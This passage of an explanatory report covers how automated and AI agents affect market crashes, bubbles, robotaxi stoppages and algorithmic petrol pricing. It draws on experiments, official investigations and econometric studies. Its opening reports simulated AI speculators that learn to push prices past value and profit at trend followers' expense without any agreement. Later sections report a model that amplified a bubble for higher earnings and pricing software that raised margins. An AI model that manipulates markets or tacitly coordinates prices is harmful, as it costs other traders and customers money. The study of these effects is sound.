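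In the newer experiment, the speculators had a planning module that let them anticipate how acting now would change the situation later. The market also contained trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and investors with limited means to correct mispricing. Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy until the price passes 110, trend followers join in and push it to 120, and the speculators sell to them as it falls. Prices then swing further than the news justifies, and the trend followers lose money.

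The speculators kept this up without an agreement, which is surprising given two obstacles that Dou (2026) describes in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that deviated. The speculators nevertheless learned rules, triggered by price levels, that overcame both obstacles when trend following was strong.

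In such a market, the share of traders who follow trends matters more than the share who are AI speculators, since a few speculators are enough. Some of the trend followers could be AI agents too. Kohli cites research in which language models' forecasts of returns extended recent trends about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. If household assistants traded on such forecasts, a growing share of them in the market could make the speculators' strategy profitable for a handful of more sophisticated agents.

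Goldstein argues that these experiments transfer to real markets more easily than experiments with people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. But a larger difference remains, which is that the algorithms learned in a market the researchers designed, with a fixed set of participants. In a real market, trend followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or leave, and learning by trial and error would cost the speculators real money.

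### Bubbles in markets of language models

People readily create bubbles in laboratory markets, even when they can work out what a share is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average payment of 0.7 per period was 5% of 14, the same return as cash.

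The average price in 19 markets of human traders had a root mean squared error of about 21 relative to that value. The error was about 5 in markets of 20 GPT-3.5 agents, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents running on the same model also ended with more similar results than people did. These findings suggest that replacing people with AI agents would make bubbles smaller, although a clear bubble formed in one of three runs when the researchers put six different models in one market.

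Later tests with more models were less reassuring. Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models in almost the same market and found bubbles that ranged from almost none with DeepSeek V3 to severe with Llama 3.1 70B. The agents based their forecasts heavily on recent price changes and, unlike many human investors, traded closely in line with those forecasts. During bubbles, they more often wrote that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to someone else later.

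Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where forecasts alone determine the price. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods, and the market price is:

(Average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60, the true value, if everyone forecasts 60, and 98 if everyone forecasts 100. Forecasts are therefore largely self-fulfilling, and agents that expect a rise to continue can push the price far above 60. In markets of six copies of the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and four of those did so every time. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets.

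The difference from the earlier result is due partly to the models and partly to the incentives. Agents in this market earn money only for accurate forecasts, so they profit from predicting a bubble while it lasts. In the market with a final buyback, an agent that pays 30 for a share and can't resell it gets back 14.

Saxena and colleagues also mixed six models, of which only two produced bubbles on their own. In 50 runs that differed only by chance, bubbles formed about half the time, sometimes after 25 calm periods. The two models that normally stayed near 60 also started to follow the trend, which made the bubbles larger than they could otherwise have been.

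GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each kept the price steady when they traded only with copies of themselves. The researchers also put each one among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produces bubbles. GPT-5 Mini switched to following the trend gradually and made the price swings smaller. Gemini 3 Flash began to predict what the other agents would forecast and made the swings larger. It also earned more, 536 points per period compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, so an owner choosing between the two on past earnings would pick the one that made the market less stable.

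## Case reports of market crashes and robotaxi stoppages

In a simulated market, whether there is a critical share of agents can depend on how the designer makes orders move the price. Real crashes and traffic jams don't depend on such modeling choices, and investigators can sometimes reconstruct them second by second. But each one happened only once, at one share of agents, so an investigation can explain how the harm spread much better than it can show whether fewer agents would have prevented it.

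### October 1987 and August 2007

The Brady commission, which investigated the 1987 crash for the US president, calculated that portfolio insurers sold about $2 billion of shares on 19 October, roughly a tenth of that day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They also sold about $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. This was more than 40% of futures trading, excluding trades that floor traders made for themselves. The insurers' share was far smaller by Leland's measure, which put the same sales at less than 0.2% of the market.

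The insurers' selling was also predictable. By the end of the previous week, prices had fallen so far that their formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that more selling was coming, and some sold first. Prices began to recover on 20 October, after the Federal Reserve promised to keep the financial system supplied with cash and many companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, though it is unknown how much each of these helped.

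In 2007, many hedge funds used computers to choose some shares to buy and others to bet against, a mix meant to protect them from movements of the whole market. From 7 to 9 August, many of these quantitative funds lost heavily at the same time because they had similar holdings rather than a common selling rule. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, applied a simple strategy of this type to the actual prices. It lost about 7% over the three days, although the broad market rose on the first two, and regained about 6% on the fourth.

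Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against, so those funds had to cut their positions too. The pattern resembles Saurabh Kohli's simulation, in which strong shared opinions crowded clients into particular companies without making market-wide falls worse. However, the funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo inferred their explanation from prices. The funds' share of trading is also unknown. The quick rebound suggests that the forced selling had ended or that new buyers had arrived.

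### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The evidence on the 2010 crash is much better, because the exchange at its centre recorded which account made each trade. The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 pm in New York, standing orders to buy the E-mini, a heavily traded index future, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, then began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls.

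| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
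| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The new program completed its sale in about 20 minutes.

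Trading volume can be a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. Once they had bought about 3,300, they began to sell, often to one another. The program was set to sell at 9% of trading volume, so each resale made it sell faster, even though nobody had agreed to keep the contracts for long. If every contract it sold changed hands 11 times within a minute, the program would sell about one more contract in response. With more resales than that, its sales would keep growing without any new seller, which is a loop gain above 1.

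Meanwhile, too few buyers were willing to hold the contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some longer-term investors sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts and others bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. By the pause, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. If it completed the order, it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, roughly two and a half times as fast as before, while prices were rising rapidly. The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself, because the market could absorb faster selling once buyers had returned.

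### How safety pauses removed the buyers

Individual shares crashed for a different reason. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45, many of these systems stopped at the same time. Staff had to judge whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether they had missed news of a disaster. Some firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Firms that switched to manual trading could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

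Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, which are prices far from the market that firms post only to meet a duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled them.

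Pausing protected each firm from trading on bad data, but when many firms paused together, they removed the buyers that others relied on. A measure of how many agents sell at the same time would miss this kind of homogeneity, because the harm came from agents that stopped trading.

### Whether fast traders made the crash worse

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade during market hours from 3 to 6 May. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders for trading most often and keeping their holdings small. They measured how these traders' holdings changed with the price each second. As prices fell during the crash, this relationship did not differ significantly from that on other days.

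The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 1,500. Together they could not have filled a gap of 30,000 contracts. Traders who bought E-minis while selling the equivalent shares filled most of it, which spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

The fast traders could have done harm without changing their behaviour. In a December 2010 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. Selling quickly after buying may do little damage when other buyers are waiting, but much more when those buyers have gone.

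High-frequency traders' behaviour on ordinary days also makes this plausible. When a trader sells to someone whose order is already waiting, the sale uses up part of the demand at that price. High-frequency traders normally made 34% of such sales, but 55% of those just before the price dropped to a lower level. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as a result of speed, because the fastest traders can sell to slower ones before the slower ones update their orders. This tends to push prices in the direction they were about to move.

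The finding of no change is based on only about 800 seconds of falling prices, so the test could have missed a moderate change. The study is also not fully independent of the official account, because the SEC and CFTC staffs drew part of that account from a preliminary version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

### Other explanations of the 2010 crash

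In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His program's orders made up 20–29% of all standing orders to sell E-minis, according to the court order as reported by Hedgeweek, a trade publication. He cancelled them at 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall.

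Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, doubt that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They studied both standing orders and trades in the E-mini and found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders were, were almost unrelated to later price changes. They think Waddell & Reed's sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain the crash. But they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to Sarao's orders and helped drive other traders away, because the programs' code isn't public. Sarao's admission doesn't settle the question either, since he could have contributed to an imbalance without causing the crash.

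Waddell & Reed also disputed its role, pointing out that its sales were only about 1% of the day's volume, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. The daily figure is not very informative, because the firm's program targeted 9% of volume during the minutes when the price collapsed.

A third explanation is that the trading that links markets broke down. Traders normally keep prices on different exchanges in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen give what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving a seller on one exchange with only the buyers there. An article about their work in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were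 also the first to crash. But cross-market firms told the official investigators that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares at the time, though some could have done less of this than usual.

Even the reason for the recovery is uncertain. The SEC–CFTC report credits the five-second pause with easing selling pressure and giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found that something else changed at nearly the same time. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The label may have reassured traders who had left because the prices they saw made no sense. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays could simply have been a result of heavy trading.

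### The same agent share on calmer days

High-frequency traders had a smaller share of E-mini trading on the day of the crash than on the three days before it:

| Period | High-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume |
|---|---|
| 3–5 May, daily average | 34% |
| 6 May, whole day | 29% |
| 6 May, 2:41–2:44 pm | Over 33% |
| 6 May, 2:45:13–2:45:27 pm | About 49% |

The first two figures are from Kirilenko and colleagues, and the others are from the official report. None is a full agent share, because they all leave out Waddell & Reed's program and other automated traders. But they show that the measured share rose sharply only in the last seconds of the fall, so a daily average would have given no warning. That rise was at least partly a result of the crash, as other traders left and the fast ones traded among themselves.

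A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues suggests that a more useful measure is the number of fast traders who use up standing orders relative to the number of long-term investors. The chance of a flash crash in their model depends on this ratio, which can jump within a minute if investors leave, even if no new agents enter the market.

They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the futures exchange handled more electronic messages than ever before. World events had unsettled investors on both days, and prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but there was no flash crash on the 2011 date. This is a single comparison, with a day chosen because it resembled the crash day. Estimating the risk at a given agent share would require counting all the days with a similar share and similar stress, including the many that nobody investigated because nothing went wrong.

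Case reports also can't show what people would have done in the agents' place. People carried out much of the trading in 1987, when prices fell much further than in 2010 and took months to recover. In 2010, people took over from the paused systems, and many decided to leave the market. A market with only human traders might have fallen more slowly on 6 May, because people could not have resold 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. It might also have had fewer standing orders to buy.

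### Treasury bonds in 2014 and the lack of a confirmed AI case since

Between 9:33 and 9:45 am on 15 October 2014, the price of American government bonds rose sharply and fell back. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Such a large move is very rare in this market without major news. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a joint investigation by five government bodies found no clear cause for the swing.

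Firms that trade at high speed with their own money made more than half of the trades that day. They kept trading during the swing but offered fewer standing orders, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. As in 2010, trading volume was high but the market had little capacity to absorb a large order. The price came back by itself, without a trading halt. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may have become a normal feature of automated markets.

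No published official investigation appears to have established that AI agents built on language models caused or worsened a market crash in 2025 or 2026. The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that these agents are safe, because trading records identify accounts but usually don't show whether a language model made the decision. Investigations can also take months or years. The main report on the 2010 crash took almost five months, the one on the 2014 swing took nine months, and the accusation against Sarao came five years after the 2010 crash. If agents had contributed to a price swing in the autumn of 2026, an official finding might not appear until well into 2027.

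Older programs have reacted to false text. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged briefly before recovering. An agent that can read any web page could encounter such a message in many more places, but it may also be better at checking whether the message is true.

### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies know which cars are automated, so fleet failures are easier to attribute than market crashes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

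The cars could generally handle dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request confirmation from a remote employee before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer and added to congestion on already overcrowded streets.

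Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the congestion continued and the city urged people to stay off the roads, the company suspended its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It soon began updating the whole fleet so that cars would have information about regional power cuts and cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

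Waymo's account doesn't give the number of cars that stopped, the number of requests or the length of the delays. It also mentions only the surge in requests, although Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut disrupted mobile networks too. If cars also had trouble reaching the remote staff, a larger team would have solved only part of the problem.

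Stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre at Stanford University, drew attention to images of this. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. An employee could respond correctly to one car's request and still leave it stuck behind another car that was waiting for a response.

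### When every car needs help at once

A simple model shows why a support team that copes easily on normal days can suddenly fail. Suppose that each car drives for an average of T minutes before it needs help, and that an employee takes h minutes to help it. Each car then needs an employee for a fraction h/(T + h) of the time. A team of S employees can therefore keep up with a fleet of at most:

N* = S × (T + h) / h

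This example uses invented numbers because Waymo has not published its own. If a team of 20 people handles robotaxis' requests for help, each request takes half a minute, and a car normally needs help once every two hours, the team can support about 4,800 cars. During a power cut, cars meet traffic lights that are out all over the city and might need help after every 15 minutes of driving. The same team can then support only 620 cars.

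Beyond that limit, the team completes 40 requests a minute however many cars are waiting. Only 600 cars can be on the move, because 600 cars that each ask every 15 minutes produce exactly 40 requests a minute. All the others are standing still:

| Cars in the fleet | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 16 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 400 | 10 minutes |
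| 2,000 | 1,400 | 35 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 500 to 1,000 cars multiplies the number of stopped cars by 25. The number of stoppages depends on the size of the fleet relative to the support team, so robotaxis could reach the limit of 620 cars while they are still a small share of the city's traffic. The calculation leaves out poor mobile connections, which would lower the limit to 320 cars if they doubled the time per request to one minute. It also leaves out the chance that a stopped car blocks others that don't need help.

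Normal operations give little warning of a surge in requests for help. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each ask for help every two hours sends about 500 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, their number typically varies by only about 22 from hour to hour, and the team of 20 is busy about a fifth of the time. The requests are no longer independent in a power cut, which gives every car the same reason to ask for help. A manager who has seen only normal operations might reasonably conclude that the team is too large.

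Adding staff raises the limit in proportion, and software that needs help half as often roughly doubles it. Waymo's update takes the second approach, which should help in the next power cut but won't necessarily help with a shared trigger that nobody has anticipated. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), two specialists in automated driving, Cummings and Koopman, argued that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman was particularly worried about an earthquake, in which stopped cars could block emergency vehicles.

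Waymo's growth makes the ratio of cars to support staff important. The company was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Dimauro reported that it plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, more than four times the number Rivers gave for November 2026. If one support team serves every city, spreading the fleet out should help, because a power cut in San Francisco would not affect the cars in Phoenix and staff could concentrate on San Francisco. But a large enough backlog there could delay help for cars in other cities. A fault in software that every car runs would remove the benefit of spreading them out.

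### Later stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China. Traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm. Some passengers stayed in the cars for up to 90 minutes, some because they couldn't open the doors and others because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. This account comes from *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously And No One Really Knows Why* (2026), an article by a writer called Spooky on the website Oddity Central, which cites the police.

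The cause was still unclear when that article was published. So many cars from one company stopping at about the same time suggests a fault in something they shared, such as software, a server or a network connection. If so, the event differs from the one in San Francisco, where most of the harm came from cars waiting for help with a decision they could often make alone. In Wuhan, the support team would have mainly affected how long the stoppage lasted. Without a technical report, we can't tell whether the 100 cars were all those affected or whether a larger fleet would have had more stranded cars.

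The next large stoppage in San Francisco had a more ordinary trigger, heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and the company blamed the congestion, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The stranded cars then blocked traffic themselves, Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

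Here, tow trucks were in short supply, and they had to drive through the same jam as everyone else. Remote staff can answer a question in seconds, but they couldn't solve this problem because they can't recharge a battery. The two San Francisco events were therefore limited by different kinds of support, and the software update after the power cut could not have increased towing capacity. Sending fewer cars to the fireworks, or only cars with plenty of charge, might have helped more.

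### What human drivers would have done

Most of the cars that stopped in December would probably have moved on sooner with human drivers, who don't need permission from a common support team to cross a junction where the signals are out. But we can't tell from this how much the robotaxis added to the city's delays. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. The company has an interest in that explanation, but dark signals would have slowed human drivers too.

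A fair test would compare junctions where robotaxis stopped with similar dark junctions where none did, using the movements of all the vehicles. It should also count crashes, because a cautious car that blocks a junction for five minutes may avoid a collision that a bolder driver would have caused. The success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings without the number of failed ones. Waymo also hasn't reported how many smaller power cuts its cars passed through without a backlog, or how many cars were on the road each time. Data on those power cuts would most directly show how large a fleet its support team could handle.

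## Studies of real markets as algorithms spread

Researchers who follow a market for years can test whether trouble becomes more common as the agent share rises, which investigators of a single crash cannot do. But other things usually change along with automation. Trading firms tend to automate first in the stocks that are easiest to trade, so those stocks would look healthier than others even if the algorithms had no effect. A financial crisis can also happen in the same years that computers get faster. How much we can learn from a study depends largely on how well its comparison separates the effect of algorithms from these other factors.

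### Price jumps too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that American share prices show a boundary between two kinds of market. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), defines a price fall as an extreme event if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and lost more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Upward spikes had to meet the same thresholds in the opposite direction. The researchers found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, which is a dozen or more per trading day across all the shares. Events lasting 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900–1,000.

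The sizes of the slower events followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size of a jump makes it rarer by the same factor whatever the starting size. This pattern broke down as the researchers included shorter and shorter events, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so they concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer time scales, while machines alone set them on shorter ones.

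Their explanation is a version of the minority game. If agents use the last m price movements, the market contains 2^(m+1) truly different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and many of them end up using the same strategy. The model's formulas show how much this matters for 100 agents:

| Price movements used (m) | Different strategies | Size of price fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
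| 7 | 256 | about 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 to 20 |
| Coin tosses, for comparison | – | 10 |

This transition concerns how long events last. Johnson and colleagues did not compare days with few algorithms to days with many, so even if they are right, they have found a critical time scale, not a critical share of agents. They also didn't know who made any of the trades, and they acknowledge that choosing between their explanation and others may require data on traders' identities. They suggest that the gap between 650 and 950 milliseconds exists because people react faster to falls, since most of them own shares. This is plausible, but they could have explained many other pairs of numbers in a similar way.

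The timing data are another weakness. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading in one stock and shows that trades took varying amounts of time to reach the system-wide record, where waves of successive trades appeared at the same moment. A study that relies on reporting times could therefore make some events look shorter than they were, or put trades from two exchanges in the wrong order. It is unclear how many of the 18,520 events this would affect.

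Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, propose a simpler cause, a brief shortage of standing orders. They applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Just over half of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 events, 444 of them in the shares of American Airlines. They attribute that day's events to a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet against a share had to buy it back. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969.

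Several patterns support this explanation. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began. The largest jumps in these prices tended to follow small amounts of trading, as one would expect if few orders were left to use up. Most events occurred just after the market opened at 9:30 am or after it closed at 4 pm, when traders are placing or withdrawing many orders. An earlier study of 2007 and 2008 found that a single large order triggered the event in 60% of cases, and a person could have placed that order as easily as a program.

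Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the events do not depend on the mix of traders, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They had no data on traders' identities either, and no period of mostly human trading for comparison. Estimates of high-frequency traders' share of American volume between 2006 and 2018 range from 26% to 61%, and other algorithms traded much of the rest. They also say that shortages of orders begin when traders cancel orders, and in Tokyo, for instance, high-speed traders make most cancellations. A high agent share could therefore help explain the events by contributing to these shortages.

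### Correlated algorithms in currency markets

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used data that both of these studies lacked. Its records came from the market in which banks trade currencies with one another, and showed how much people and computers each bought and sold every minute. They covered most such trading worldwide in three currency pairs (euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen) from 2003 to 2007, while algorithmic trading was still spreading.

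The algorithms' trades were correlated, but the researchers found no sign that this harmed the market on average, and no clear rise in volatility. The correlation suggests that the algorithms' strategies were less varied than people's, so there were effectively fewer decision makers, which should have made exchange rates less stable.

Because traders might switch their programs on when a market is already calm or busy, the researchers used changes in the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading. Banks install this equipment over months, so one day's volatility can't cause the change. A slow trend can still coincide with other slow trends, which makes the method better at ruling out daily coincidences than yearly ones.

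The correlation may have done little harm because of the strategies the algorithms were using. One common strategy exploits inconsistencies among three exchange rates. Suppose a euro buys $1.25 and a dollar buys 100 yen, so a euro should buy 125 yen. If it buys 126, a program can turn one euro into 126 yen, the yen into $1.26, and the dollars into 1.008 euros. Every program that detects this makes the same three trades, and together these trades push the rates back into line. Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading helped remove such inconsistencies. They also found that people's trades still accounted for more of the variation in exchange rates than computers' trades did.

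These agents all responded to the same mispricing, much as the simulated traders in Ross and colleagues' study improved prices when they shared accurate information. It is different when a falling price makes every program sell, and an average over five fairly quiet years would include few examples of that.

### Ordinary days and extreme moves

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, made the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of algorithms on share trading. They used a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its best buying and selling prices, for some shares earlier than for others. The change gave algorithms fresher prices, and its timing did not depend on whether a share had recently become easier to trade. Measuring algorithmic trading by the volume of electronic messages, they estimated that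 it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies, so investors paid less to trade.

Trading can be cheap on most days even if buyers are scarce on a few. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) defined a price movement as extreme if it was among the largest 0.1% of ten-second changes. A six-and-a-half-hour trading day contains 2,340 ten-second intervals, so an average share has about two extreme movements a day, most of them much smaller than a crash.

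When a single share had an extreme price movement, high-frequency traders usually bought while others were selling and sold while others were buying, which would have dampened the movement. There was little evidence that they caused it. But when several shares had extreme movements at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied.

A trading firm can absorb a loss on one share while the others behave normally, but when many shares move at once, all its positions are strained together, and so are its rivals'. Waymo's support team had the same weakness in the power cut. A supervisor who tested these traders on one share at a time would miss it and conclude that they stabilise the market.

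### Petrol stations with pricing algorithms

Share trading has thousands of participants, which makes it hard to say who reacts to whom. A small town with two petrol stations is much easier to study. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They compared stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays for it. A 2020 version by Assad and colleagues gives these results for markets with exactly two stations:

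| Stations using an algorithm | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

Across all markets with competitors, adoption raised margins by 9%. It had no such effect on stations with no local competitor.

The software did not raise margins at stations without competitors. If it raised margins elsewhere by forecasting demand better or cutting waste, these stations should have benefited too, so the finding suggests that the software changed how stations competed.

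Speed could explain why both stations need an algorithm for high prices to last. Suppose that two stations each sell 100 litres an hour with a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns €18 an hour until the other responds. A price war then leaves both with €5 an hour. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the price cut brings in an extra €80, and the price war has to last 16 hours to cancel that gain. If the rival responds in six minutes, the extra profit is 80 cents, which about ten minutes of price war would cancel. Two fast stations therefore have little reason to undercut each other. If only one is fast, it can still profit from undercutting its slow rival, so the high price doesn't last.

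These numbers are invented, and the same results could arise in another way. If both stations buy software from one supplier, the supplier could coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this possibility in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A competition authority could act more easily against a common supplier than against two programs that had each learned not to start a price war. In Werner's laboratory markets with two sellers, prices also rose only when both used an algorithm, and those algorithms had learned separately.

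No public record shows which German stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. They looked for abrupt, lasting changes in signs of algorithmic pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival's price change. Most of these changes came around when the software became widely available, which supports the inference. Some stations will still be in the wrong group, perhaps because a new manager started to change prices more often. Such random mistakes usually make the difference between groups look smaller than it is.

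Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect tougher competition may be more likely to. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters. When a headquarters adopts the software nationwide, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, for reasons unrelated to local competition. The method would fail if the headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as a loyalty scheme. But a national scheme should also have affected stations without competitors, and their margins didn't rise.

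The harm to customers grows with the number of pairs of adopters, just as deadlocks between automated cars do. If every station had the same independent chance of adopting, average margins in two-station markets would be about 1% higher when 20% of stations had adopted, 7% at 50% and 18% at 80%.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Advice from chatbots is harder to study because nobody records which trades follow from it. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses service failures instead. ChatGPT had 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. The paper compares trading in 2,340 stocks popular with private investors during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same times of day on the five previous trading days.

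| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of trades by private investors | −6.3% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −2.5% |
| Volatility over five minutes | −9.0% |
| Part of volatility specific to a company | −12.1% |
| Part of volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Part of volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during outages. The single pattern that best explained movements across the market accounted for 11.4% of the variation then, compared with 17.0% at normal times. He concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike, so errors that used to cancel out now move the whole market.

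The outages are close to an experiment because a software bug at OpenAI is unrelated to that day's share prices. Using OpenAI's incident reports, He identified causes for 11 of the 21 outages, all of them technical. The fall in private investors' trading remained after He excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. It did not appear when He repeated the analysis with each outage dated one day earlier.

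The size of the effect is still hard to believe, because the market-wide part of volatility fell by more than a quarter while private investors made only 6% fewer trades. This could happen if the remaining trades became much less alike, but the study had no data on individual accounts or on what people asked ChatGPT. Market-wide volatility is also the same for every share at a given moment, so the 1.56 million observations effectively amount to only 21 outages, and a few unusually calm ones could strongly influence the estimate. The study's calculations allow for this at least in part. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

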